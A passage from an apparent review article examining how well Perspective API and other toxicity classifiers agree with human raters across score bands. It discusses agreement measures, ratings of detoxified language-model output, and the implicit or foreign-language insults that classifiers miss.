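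correlation = S/√(S² + N²)

S is the standard deviation of the scores, and N is the typical error from asking three people instead of everyone. Narrowing the range from the whole scale to 0–0.1 cuts S from 0.29 to 0.029 but only cuts N from 0.24 to 0.12. This lowers the correlation, an effect called range restriction. Using 30 raters per text would raise the correlation in the lowest band to about 0.6.

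*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports what looks like the same effect in legal texts. Two annotators rated nearly every summary 4 or 5, and their agreement was much lower on kappa and correlation than on measures designed for bunched ratings. Their correlation was 0.86 on a count that varied widely from case to case. Counting may be easier than rating, so range restriction is not the only possible explanation.

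Correlation is undefined when one rater gives every item the same score. In *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025), a language model rated every conversation 5, "not toxic at all". Human raters averaged 4.70, with a standard deviation of 0.74. The paper concludes that people and the model broadly agreed. Their averages were close, but the human raters saw differences between conversations that the model's ratings don't reflect.

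Kappa has a similar problem when researchers combine groups with different prevalence. In Rein and colleagues' study, the clinicians' kappa was 0.64 over all criteria together but averaged 0.43 across the seven types of criterion. Kappa for all score bands together can also be much higher than kappa within any one band, partly because agreement on which texts are obviously toxic and which are obviously harmless raises it.

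### Root mean square error

Correlation measures whether scores and ratings rise together, not how close they are. If three texts score 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 and the shares of people who find them toxic are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is perfect, but every score is far too low. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) instead treats agreement between continuous measurements as closeness to the line on which both readings are equal.

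Root mean square error measures this closeness. It is the square root of the average squared difference between each text's score and its average human rating. In the example it is 0.39. It can be calculated even when correlation is undefined. For the model that rated every conversation 5, the published mean and standard deviation imply an error of about 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

Root mean square error makes classifiers look good when few texts are toxic. Suppose raters unanimously find 10 of 1,000 texts toxic and the other 990 harmless, and a useless classifier scores every text 0.02. Its error is only 0.10. A perfect classifier, which predicts the exact share of people who would call a text toxic, has an error of 0.29 when tested with three raters on texts that score about 0.5, because people disagree most about those texts.

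Within-band correlation makes agreement in a low band look worse than agreement across the full scale, while root mean square error makes it look better than agreement in the middle of the scale. A fair comparison between bands needs two reference values for each band: the result a perfect classifier would get with the same number of raters, and the result of giving every text the same score.

### Mean, majority and any-rater rules

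All of these measures also depend on how researchers combine several ratings of one text. Suppose one person in five would find a text toxic, and three randomly chosen people rate it. Their mean rating is 0.2 on average. If researchers label the text toxic when a majority of the three raters do, it gets that label 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If they require only one of the three, it gets the label 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

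| Share of people who find the text toxic | Majority of three | Majority of five | Any of three | Any of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 6% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 49% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% | 99.97% |

Under majority rule, adding raters makes the label match the majority view more reliably, so a view that one person in five holds is lost more often. Rein and colleagues took the majority vote of three clinicians on 2,908 judgments, and 726 of the resulting labels (25%) left out a dissenting vote.

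The mean of the raters' labels is the right measure for testing whether a score is accurate as a probability, because Perspective API was trained to predict the share of raters who call a text toxic. When the labels are yes or no, the mean for each text shows how its raters split, but averaging over a whole collection loses that information. A collection mean of 0.02 could come from 2% of texts that every rater calls toxic, or from 10% that one rater in five calls toxic.

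The mean of graded ratings can hide disagreement even about a single text. On a scale from 0 to 2, three 0s and three 2s have the same mean as six 1s. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) propose an opposition index to measure such splits. It is twice the smaller of the shares of ratings at the low and high ends of the scale, multiplied by the share outside the middle. The index is 1 for an even split between the extremes. It is 0.8 for a comment that condemns men for calling their girlfriends "bitches", which three raters scored 0 and two scored 2. The models that Zhang and Çöltekin trained to predict the index from the text often underestimated it for the most divisive items, so researchers cannot rely on such models to recover a split they did not record.

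Majority rule suits decisions that should reflect the typical reader's judgment, such as whether to remove a comment, and it filters out careless ratings. The any-rater rule suits a search for texts that might hurt someone, where missing a harmful text is worse than flagging a harmless one. Welbl and colleagues, who used the mean rating, mention the any-rater rule as an alternative.

When almost nothing is toxic, most of the texts flagged under the any-rater rule can be mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 texts each seem toxic to one person in five, and that each rater mistakenly flags 2% of the other 990. With three raters per text, the any-rater rule flags about 63 texts, of which 58 are mistakes. Majority rule flags about two and misses nearly all of the 10. A second round of ratings on the 63 texts would help separate the mistakes from the texts that some people do find toxic, because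 the latter are more likely to be flagged again.

### What a study has to report

The four counts in a table like the one for 1,000 texts are enough to calculate raw agreement, kappa, AC1, and positive and negative agreement, so a study that publishes them for each score band lets readers choose their own measure. They need some further information to interpret the result:

- how the researchers chose the texts, and the weights that undo any oversampling
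- the number of raters per text, the rule for combining their labels, and the classifier's cut-off
- agreement between raters in the same band, as a benchmark for agreement with the classifier
- a confidence interval for each figure
- the main coefficient, chosen before seeing the results, and at least one alternative, as Menzner and Leidner recommend

Oversampling high-scoring texts usually raises the prevalence of toxicity in the sample, and with it kappa and alpha. Welbl and colleagues oversampled such texts and weighted the ratings to compensate. Their alpha of 0.49 for the unchanged model is comparable with an alpha from a random sample of that model's output only if they also used those weights to calculate the 0.49.

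The intervals matter because a few texts can change the figures. If the two raters had flagged 2 texts in common instead of 5, while each still flagged 20 in all, kappa would have been 0.08, and with 8 in common it would have been 0.39. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares two models' labels for research papers, gives raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for each label, and calculates 95% intervals by resampling the data 2,000 times within each group of papers. Where every label in a group is the same, it reports kappa as undefined but still gives the other two figures.

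Publishing every rater's label and every text's score would let other researchers try a different cut-off or a different rule for combining ratings. Perspective API's scores are the most urgent to publish because the service is about to close.

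## Where raters and classifiers diverge, by score band

Two studies from 2021 compare human ratings with Perspective API's toxicity scores in separate score bands. One used online comments, and the other used text that a language model generated before and after detoxification. Together they test claim 1, that raters and the classifier disagree most about low-scoring texts, and claim 2, that once a model's toxicity rate is low, most of the texts the classifier still flags are harmless.

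### A survey of 17,280 people

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Five people rated each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". They read each comment without the surrounding conversation because the classifier scores it that way too.

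After pilot surveys, the researchers chose the word "toxic" because people understood it more broadly than "hateful" or "offensive". They chose to collect five ratings per comment after a pilot in which 100 people rated 200 comments, with ten people rating each one. After five ratings, the share of raters who called a comment toxic was close to its final value for 78% of the comments, compared with 37% after two.

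A random sample would have been mostly harmless, so Kumar and colleagues used the classifier to choose comments. In another pilot, 200 people rated 80 comments from each 0.1-wide score band, and they disagreed with each other most about comments scoring between 0.5 and 0.8. The main survey took half of its comments from that range and only 5% from each of the bands at the two ends. Even 5% is about 5,400 comments, so sampling error is at most about 1.3 percentage points in any band.

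| Toxicity score | Agreement between raters (pilot) | Accuracy of the classifier | Root mean square error | Comments toxic to most raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–0.1 | 90% | 0.98 | 0.12 | 2% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 80% | 0.93 | 0.18 | 7% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 76% | 0.90 | 0.24 | 10% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 71% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 15% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 65% | 0.81 | 0.36 | 19% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 68% | 0.76 | 0.42 | 24% |
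| 0.7–0.8 | 65% | 0.50 | 0.48 | – |
| 0.8–0.9 | 76% | 0.37 | 0.55 | 37% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 80% | 0.51 | 0.55 | 51% |

Accuracy is the share of comments that the classifier and the raters labelled the same way. Kumar and colleagues treated the raters' label as toxic if the median rating was at least "moderately toxic", which requires at least three of the five raters to choose that rating or a higher one. They treated the classifier's label as toxic if the score was above 0.75.

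The last column follows from the accuracy figures. Below 0.7 the classifier passes every comment, so an accuracy of 0.98 means that most raters found 2% of the comments toxic. Above 0.8 it flags every comment, so the accuracy equals the share that most raters found toxic. The 0.7–0.8 band contains the 0.75 cut-off, so we can infer little about that share from the band's accuracy of 0.50. If half of its comments fall on each side of the cut-off and the same share is toxic on both sides, the accuracy is 0.50 whatever that share is.

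Claim 1 does not hold for these data. Most raters disagreed with the classifier on 2% of the comments that scored below 0.1 and on about half of those that scored above 0.9.

### How much disagreement to expect

Some disagreement would remain even if every score were accurate. Comments that score about 0.05 should be toxic to 5% of people on average, so between 0.1% and 6% of them should be toxic to at least three of five raters. The low figure applies if the comments are all equally likely to offend, and the high one if a few offend many people and the rest offend nobody. The observed 2% is within this range. For comments that score about 0.95, the range is 94% to 99.9%, but the observed figure is 51%.

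Disagreement among raters does not explain the gap either. In the top band, raters agreed with each other 80% of the time in the pilot, but their majority agreed with the classifier only 51% of the time in the main survey. In the lowest band, the figures were 90% and 98%. Agreement with one other person differs slightly from agreement with a majority, but the 29-point gap in the top band is too large for that to matter much. Raters agreed with each other only about two-thirds of the time on comments scored between 0.5 and 0.8, many of which have no clear right answer.

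Kumar and colleagues' results are also similar to those for the British election tweets that Vidgen and colleagues labelled. For those tweets, a score of 0.7 meant about a 20% chance that most of five raters would find the tweet toxic. In Kumar and colleagues' data, the figure is 24% for scores between 0.6 and 0.7.

The root mean square errors are weaker evidence, because they exaggerate the problem at the top of the scale. The researchers rescaled the average rating to run from 0 for "not at all toxic" to 1 for "extremely toxic" and compared it with the score. But Perspective API predicts what share of people will find a comment toxic, not how toxic they will find it. If all five raters call a comment "moderately toxic", its rescaled rating is 0.5. A classifier that correctly predicts that everyone will find it toxic scores it near 1, which counts as an error of nearly 0.5. Much of the 0.55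 error in the top band could come from this mismatch.

The accuracy figures depend on using "moderately toxic" as the threshold. About 47% of all comments had a median rating of at least "slightly toxic", but only about a fifth reached "moderately toxic". With a lower threshold, some false positives at high classifier scores would count as correct flags, and some correct passes at low scores would count as misses. Kumar and colleagues have published their ratings, so others can repeat the comparison with a different threshold.

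### Harmless comments with an objector

Where classifiers agree with human raters about low-scoring comments, they agree with the majority, and a minority may still object. Among comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", only 28% got that rating from all five raters. For the other 72%, one or two of the five chose "slightly toxic" or worse.

This does not support claim 1, because the 28% covers comments from the whole scale, and half of the sample scored between 0.5 and 0.8, where raters disagree most. Unanimity among five people is also hard to reach. If each rater had an independent 22% chance of choosing "slightly toxic" or worse, all five would choose "not at all toxic" about 28% of the time.

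Raters were even less unanimous about toxic comments. All five gave the same rating to 15% of the whole sample, and nearly all of these were comments that everyone called "not at all toxic" (28% of 53% of the sample, or 14.8%). Still, a developer who wants text that nobody objects to cannot rely on a majority's approval, especially since some groups, such as people who had been targets of toxic comments, were more likely than others to rate a comment toxic.

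### What the classifier gets wrong

To understand the largest disagreements, Kumar and colleagues took the 100 comments the classifier overrated most and the 100 it underrated most. Two people sorted them by theme.

Most of the overrated comments (82%) contained profanity that the raters did not mind. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though all five raters found it not at all toxic. Another 6% were merely negative, such as "Song sucks", and 4% used a negative word for emphasis. This fits the pilot on wording, in which only 19% of people mentioned profanity or obscenity when asked what makes a comment toxic.

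Of the underrated comments, 39% attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people, and 17% were political messages. The researchers chose equal numbers of overrated and underrated comments, so these examples do not show which error is more common. The table shows this for a cut-off of 0.75. The classifier is wrong about roughly half or more of the comments above the cut-off, and about at most a quarter of those in any band up to 0.7.

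### DeepMind's ratings of model output

Kumar and colleagues studied only comments written by people, so claim 2, which concerns language models, needs other evidence. Welbl and colleagues collected human ratings of 300 texts from each of eight versions of their 1.4-billion-parameter model, one unchanged and seven detoxified.

They, too, oversampled high scores. For each version, they aimed to take 105 texts (35%) with scores between 0 and 0.25, 105 (35%) from 0.25 to 0.5, and 45 (15%) from each of the two higher bands. A quarter of the texts continued toxic prompts and the rest continued non-toxic ones. The version with all three detoxification methods produced so little high-scoring text that its top band had only 3 texts.

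Krippendorff's alpha for Welbl and colleagues' raters was 0.49 for the unchanged model and 0.48 for all versions together. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) reports an alpha of 0.32 on tweets sampled to match the normal distribution of scores. Alpha tends to be lower when toxic texts are rarer, so Welbl and colleagues' raters were not necessarily more consistent.

Detoxification worked by human judgment as well as by the classifier's. After weighting to undo the oversampling, versions with lower average scores also had lower average human ratings, with few exceptions. For individual texts, the picture is less tidy. This table gives the rank correlation between human ratings and two classifiers, Perspective API and the separate one that Welbl and colleagues trained for their output filter:

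| Version of the model | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Correlation with Perspective API | Correlation with the filter's classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Steering | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Training data filtered at 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
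| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05, output filter | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Filtering both the training data and the output cut Perspective API's correlation with human ratings from 0.49 to 0.17. With 300 texts, the 95% intervals are about 0.40 to 0.57 and 0.06 to 0.28, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. With steering alone, the correlation was 0.59, but a rise that small could be due to chance.

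A low toxicity rate does not always come with a low correlation. The version with all three methods is as detoxified as the version with a correlation of 0.17, but its own correlation is 0.49. Steering may have helped, or the sample may have contained almost no texts from the top band, where most of the classifier's mistakes were.

### Correlations within each band

Welbl and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each score band, for the unchanged model and for the version whose training data they had filtered at 0.05:

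| Model and prompts | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged, toxic prompts | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Filtered, toxic prompts | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Unchanged, non-toxic prompts | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Filtered, non-toxic prompts | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.33 |

After filtering, the correlation rose in the lowest band and fell in the top band for both kinds of prompt. If detoxification mainly made low scores unreliable, one would expect the opposite. Only the row for the unchanged model on toxic prompts fits claim 1, because its correlation was lowest in the lowest band.

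With evenly spread scores and three raters per text, even a perfect classifier's correlation would be about 0.36 in both the lowest and highest bands. The four correlations in the lowest band, 0.28 to 0.59, are close to or above that value, while three of the four in the highest band are below it.

The top-band figures rest on very few texts, however. With 45 texts and no real relationship, the correlation would still land anywhere between −0.29 and 0.29 in 95% of samples. And the 45 texts include both kinds of prompt. If a quarter of them continued toxic prompts, as in the sample as a whole, the correlations come from about 11 and 34 texts. The standard approximation gives these 95% intervals:

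| Top band (0.75–1) | Correlation | Interval with 45 texts | Interval with 11 or 34 texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged, toxic prompts | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.90 |
| Filtered, toxic prompts | 0.13 | −0.17 to 0.41 | −0.51 to 0.68 |
| Unchanged, non-toxic prompts | −0.11 | −0.39 to 0.19 | −0.43 to 0.24 |
| Filtered, non-toxic prompts | −0.33 | −0.57 to −0.04 | −0.60 to 0.01 |

The fall from 0.65 to 0.13 would be convincing if each figure came from 45 texts, but it could easily be chance if each came from 11. The actual number of texts is uncertain, partly because Welbl and colleagues sorted texts into bands by the score of the prompt and continuation together, and a toxic prompt can raise that score. The rise in the lowest band, from 0.32 to 0.59 on toxic prompts, could also be chance, since each figure comes from only about 26 texts.

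Weak correlations at the top of the scale may also come from bunched scores. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) found that Detoxify gives a wide range of toxic texts nearly identical scores, above 0.995, so there is little meaningful ranking to compare with human ratings. Perspective API may bunch scores less, since the high-scoring examples that Welbl and colleagues print range from 0.81 to 0.95.

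So the changes between model versions are suggestive at best. Still, the data show no sign of unusually poor agreement in the lowest band, so they do not support claim 1 either.

### What a detoxified model's high scores contain

The evidence for claim 2 comes from continuations that scored above 0.75. If the scores were accurate, at least three-quarters of people, on average, would find these texts toxic. After detoxification, human ratings were much lower than that, and the gap grew with stronger filtering and with combinations of methods. After the strongest interventions, most of these texts were false positives.

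With 45 texts, the share of false positives has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a version would need about 65% false positives to rule out an even split. For the version with all three methods, the top band has only 3 texts, so it provides almost no evidence. Even if raters found none of them toxic, the true share of toxic texts could be as high as 71%. The trend over several versions is therefore stronger evidence for claim 2 than the result for any one version.

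Some of the mistakes are easy to recognise. Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring continuations from a model whose training data and output were both filtered. They include descriptions of a Belgian-style ale, a music course and truffle oil. Five of the seven contain a word, such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", that begins with the letters of an ethnic slur. Those letters may have raised the scores.

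Words for identity groups are another source of high scores. In the unchanged model's output, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations and 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. After training-data filtering at 0.05, the share of continuations above 0.5 containing "gay" rose to 30.2%, and the share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One false positive, a travel text that recommended a city for a gay and lesbian weekend break, scored 0.80.

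Only some of these should be counted as mistakes. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. With 50 texts and one reader, the false-positive share could plausibly be from 20% to 47%, and the unclear cases add further uncertainty.

### Three explanations

High toxicity scores on a detoxified model's output could become less reliable for at least three reasons. One is that toxic texts become rarer, so mistakes make up a larger share of what the classifier flags, even if it is no worse at judging any given text.

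The share of flagged continuations containing "gay" rose from 4.1% to 30.2% with filtering. An 86% fall in the total number of flagged continuations would produce that rise even if the number containing "gay" stayed the same. The rough conversion of GPT-2's probability of toxicity into a rate per continuation suggests that the total fell by about 70% for continuations of 20 tokens and 88% for continuations of up to 100. Lower prevalence could therefore explain the whole rise for the longer continuations. For the shorter ones, the number of flagged continuations containing "gay" would also have to have roughly doubled for some other reason.

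The second explanation is selection by a similar classifier. An output filter removes many texts that both its own classifier and Perspective API would flag. It leaves texts that only Perspective API would flag, and those flags are more likely to be mistakes.

The correlations fit this explanation well. With the output filter alone, Perspective API's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.35, while the correlation for the filter's own classifier rose from 0.59 to 0.62. Lower prevalence should have reduced both correlations. Filtering the training data with Perspective API at a threshold of 0.05 lowered Perspective API's correlation from 0.49 to 0.30, but the other classifier's only from 0.59 to 0.54.

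Hartmann and colleagues object more generally to using the same tool to filter a model's training data and to grade the model. A model that has inherited the tool's errors gets good scores, so the grading cannot reveal them. The human ratings in Welbl and colleagues' study could expose these errors because they did not depend on the tool.

The third explanation is that the detoxified model actually writes more of the harmless text that the classifier misjudges. The evidence for this is weak. The continuations about ale and truffle oil don't establish it, because the unchanged model presumably wrote about food and drink too. A higher share of flagged texts with "gay" is evidence of a shift in content only if the number of such texts also rose.

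Counting harmless high-scoring texts per million outputs, before and after detoxification, would help distinguish the explanations. The count should stay about the same if only prevalence changed, fall more slowly than the number of toxic texts if selection occurred, and rise if the content shifted. Without that count, lower prevalence and selection together seem a sufficient explanation.

### Prompts in African American English

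Perspective API tends to give higher scores to African American English (AAE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, than to other dialects. Welbl and colleagues compared tweets in AAE with tweets in what the dataset calls White-aligned English. The AAE tweets scored 0.36 on average, compared with 0.26 for the White-aligned tweets, and 27.9% of the AAE tweets scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets.

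The researchers then used the tweets as prompts. They scored the model's continuations automatically and had people rate 100 of them for each combination of model and dialect. The human figures are average ratings, with standard errors in brackets:

| Model | Probability of toxicity, AAE | Probability of toxicity, White-aligned English | Human rating, AAE | Human rating, White-aligned English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
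| Unchanged | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

The classifier's toxicity figures are higher for AAE prompts with both models, but the raters found similar levels of toxicity for the two dialects. Welbl and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign of the limits of automatic evaluation.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the probability of toxicity is based on the worst of 25 continuations, while the human rating averages over single continuations. By the same rough arithmetic as before, 0.72 and 0.59 correspond to toxicity rates of about 5.0% and 3.5% per continuation, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. The human ratings for the unchanged model differ by 1 point, with a standard error of about 4.5. The human ratings are therefore compatible with no difference, with the classifier's difference,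 and with a difference several times as large.

The human ratings neither confirm nor refute the classifier's higher scores for AAE prompts. They also do not show that the scores for the AAE tweets themselves are fair, because people rated only the model's continuations. The raters received no instructions about dialect, and Welbl and colleagues note that some may not have known that Black speakers use certain slurs in friendly ways. The researchers still considered such words unsafe in a model's output, because a model has no identity that would entitle it to use them.

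### Human checks since 2021

Later studies mostly compare whole models or collections of text, so they are more relevant to claim 2 than to claim 1. The largest on detoxified models is *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, by Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022). They detoxified models of up to 530 billion parameters, mainly by training them further on text that Perspective API had scored as harmless. Each of 19 models continued 300 prompts 25 times. Five people rated the highest-scoring continuation from each model for each prompt, 5,700 texts in all.

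The correlation between the models' average scores and average human ratings was 0.97, which supports Welbl and colleagues' finding that detoxification also lowers toxicity as judged by humans. This is consistent with the weak correlations for individual texts, because averaging over 300 texts cancels many of the errors, and the models' average scores were far apart. Even the least toxic model in the study had a probability of toxicity of 7% on non-toxic prompts and 40% on toxic ones, compared with 1% and 8% for Welbl and colleagues' most detoxified version. The 0.97 correlation is therefore weak evidence of how well scores and ratings agree for models whose scores are all near zero.

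*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) compares a safety classifier with human annotators on responses from Qwen2-7B, an open model, before and after its weights were edited to stop unsafe replies. In English, the classifier marked 84 responses as unsafe before the edit, and two annotators marked 88. After the edit, the classifier marked 7 and the annotators marked 3. Raw agreement was 96% both times, which the paper takes as evidence that the classifier is reliable. But at least 4 of the 7 remaining flags must be false positives, because the annotators found only 3 unsafe responses. The counts are very small, and "unsafe" is broader than "toxic", but the pattern matches claim 2.

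A detector of toxic Reddit posts about AI shows the same effect without detoxification. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), it flagged 3.1% of posts in a sample from general AI communities, but humans labelled only 1.8% of the sample as toxic, so at least 42% of its flags were wrong. In a sample from polarised communities, where toxicity was much more common, it missed 22 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 25 harmless ones, so it flagged almost the same number of posts as humans labelled toxic. Of the 32 harmless posts it flagged in all, 13 criticised AI products or companies in strong language, and others were jokes, quotations or reports of harassment.

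General-purpose language models can do worse than dedicated classifiers. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had several such models label news comments from Civil Comments. Of the full set of 1.25 million comments, 7.6% were called toxic by at least half of their raters, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%. At least 65% of Haiku's flags were therefore false positives by that standard. The main cause was the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more.

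Yue also measured how often one rater flags a comment that most of the others consider harmless. This happened with 6% of harmless comments without "you" and 10% of those with four or more uses of the word. Because the collection has so few toxic comments, these rates imply that other raters would reject at least about 40% of a single person's flags. A high share of disputed flags therefore arises partly because toxicity is rare and debatable, and would persist if human raters replaced the classifier.

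Human ratings can also change with context. The original raters of Civil Comments read each comment alone and called 7.2% of a subset of replies toxic. Other raters, who could also read the comment being answered, called only 1.2% of the same replies toxic. Participants in Kumar and colleagues' survey did not have this context, so the survey may understate how many of the classifier's flags would be rejected by someone who had read the full conversation.

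Claim 2 holds for Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered models, and the later studies make it plausible for other systems, but it is not universal. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a language model to find toxic conversations on GitHub, a site for software developers. A person checked 200 conversations that the model had labelled toxic and found only 7 that were not (3.5%, 95% interval 1.4% to 7.1%). The checker was deciding whether the model's label was correct, which may have encouraged agreement.

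Whether most of a classifier's flags are wrong depends on how its false-positive rate compares with the share of texts that are toxic. If 1% of texts are toxic and a classifier catches them all, it must wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 2,700 harmless texts to keep false positives to 3.5% of its flags. Haiku wrongly flagged more than 1 in 10 of the harmless news comments. In a small test by Kumar and colleagues, Instagram's warning system for abusive comments raised no false alarms on 50 harmless comments, but it missed 109 of the 150 comments that their participants had rated most toxic.

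## Toxic text that receives low scores

Raters and the classifier can agree best about low-scoring texts even when most of the toxic texts are among them. Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs. The survey by Kumar and colleagues gives the share of online comments in each score band that most raters found toxic, and applying those shares to the outputs produces this table:

| Toxicity score | Outputs | Share toxic to most raters | Toxic outputs |
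| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–0.1 | 950 | 2% | 19 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 40 | 7% | 3 |
| 0.9–1 | 10 | 51% | 5 |

About 70% of the toxic outputs (19 of 27) score below 0.1, and a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would miss 22 of the 27. Yet it disagrees with most raters about only 2% of the texts in the lowest band, compared with about half of those in the top band. The lowest band contains more toxic outputs because it has 95 times as many outputs as the top band, even though an output in the top band is about 25 times as likely to be toxic.

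The shares come from online comments rather than model output, and the result depends heavily on the 2% figure. If less than about 0.8% of the low-scoring outputs were toxic, the lowest band would contain fewer than half of all toxic outputs. The rate could easily be that low for a detoxified model that mostly writes about harmless topics such as ale and truffle oil. Welbl and colleagues had people rate their filtered model's continuations of tweets, but those ratings are too imprecise to show whether it is.

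Careless ratings probably account for little of the 2%. If each rater mistakenly called one in 20 harmless comments toxic, at least three of the five would make that mistake on only 0.1% of comments.

Real tweets show a similar pattern. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, sampled to represent a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful under Twitter's policy at the time. The researchers ranked the tweets by Perspective API's identity-attack score, which did better than the open classifiers they tried. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2%, where roughly one tweet in 22 was hateful, compared with about one in 670 among the rest. Treating all of the lower-ranked tweets as harmless would be correct for more than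 99.8% of them but would miss about half of the hate speech.

However, hate speech is narrower than toxicity, and a tweet just outside the top 3.2% may still score well above zero. Hateful tweets generally ranked high, so many of the missed ones are probably not far below the cutoff.

### What the classifier misses

Of the 100 comments that Perspective API underrated most in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, 39% were identity attacks, 17% were political messages, 11% were adult content, and 9% were threats of violence or rape. Not all of these comments had low scores. For example, a tweet in capitals that called the Republican Party a bunch of clowns had a toxicity score of 0.48 and an average human rating of 0.75. The mix of themes could therefore be different among comments that score below 0.1.

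Another classifier could miss different kinds of toxic text. In a small test of Instagram's warning system, 47% of the 41 toxic comments it caught were identity attacks, the category that dominates Perspective API's worst misses. The researchers found no common theme in the 109 comments Instagram missed.

Text can attack a group without using a slur or a swearword. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) describes two degrees of this implicit toxicity. In the first, the writer plainly asserts something harmful in ordinary words, as in a Reddit comment from Kumar and colleagues' survey: "Kids with hoodies are going to be our future criminals." In the second, the writer states one thing and implies another. For example, a claim that Japanese people have higher IQs praises one group but can imply that others are inferior.

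A classifier trained on labelled comments learns which words and phrases tend to make people call a comment toxic. A politely worded stereotype contains few of them, and recognising it can take background knowledge about the group. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective API systematically misses implicit hate speech. They cite a 2022 study by Mihaljević and Steffen in which the API could detect antisemitism only at a very basic level.

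Political contempt is also hard to detect. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective API's scores for congressional tweets with human judgments of incivility. The highest F1 at any cut-off was 0.33. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil) and recall (the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags). If precision and recall were equal, the classifier would miss about two-thirds of the uncivil tweets, and about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Some of these errors may come from the difference between the definitions of incivility and toxicity.

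Other texts are toxic only in context, such as "in nice houses" after a prompt saying that poor people don't deserve to live. The RealToxicityPrompts test would miss that insult because it scores each continuation without its prompt. Kumar and colleagues' participants also read comments without context, so the 2% in the example doesn't include this kind of toxicity.

### Insults from other languages

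*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples of offensive words that received low scores from Perspective API. A short English sentence containing a common obscenity scored 0.97, but only 0.10 when the equivalent Hindi word replaced it. A sentence containing "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists, scored 0.18, but 0.71 when "prostitutes in the press" replaced that word. A classifier can therefore miss foreign insults even when the rest of the sentence is in a language it supports, as it was in both examples.

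To find such words systematically, Ghosh and colleagues collected 73 million tweets from seven countries and listed the words that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets. They replaced "person" in 33 template sentences, such as "You are a person", with the nouns and names from each list. They then grouped the words by how much they changed the scores and asked people in each country how offensive the words were. Local insults such as "presstitute" raised the scores less than familiar English insults, but raters in India found that group of words more offensive than the group that barely affected the scores.

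Because the method starts with high-scoring tweets, it cannot find an insult that appears only in tweets that the classifier scores low. The scores also predate the multilingual version of Perspective API that Jigsaw described in 2022, so they may have changed since.

Text in other languages does not always score too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that German text scores higher than comparable text in other languages. But Tonneau and colleagues tested hate speech detection in eight languages and found particularly poor performance in the non-European ones.

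### Datasets of implicit toxicity

Several datasets test classifiers on toxic text without obvious toxic words. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes two of the best known. Latent Hatred contains 22,056 tweets from the accounts of American extremist groups. Of these, 6,346 are implicitly hateful, and each of those is paired with a sentence stating what it implies. ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen and colleagues released in 2022, contains roughly 274,000 machine-written toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups. The toxic ones avoid slurs and profanity. A typical example claims that a group is poor because it doesn't value education.

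*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services on ToxiGen and three other datasets, using samples in which about half of the texts were toxic. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of toxic texts that the service missed, and the second is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged:

| Dataset | Perspective API | OpenAI | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
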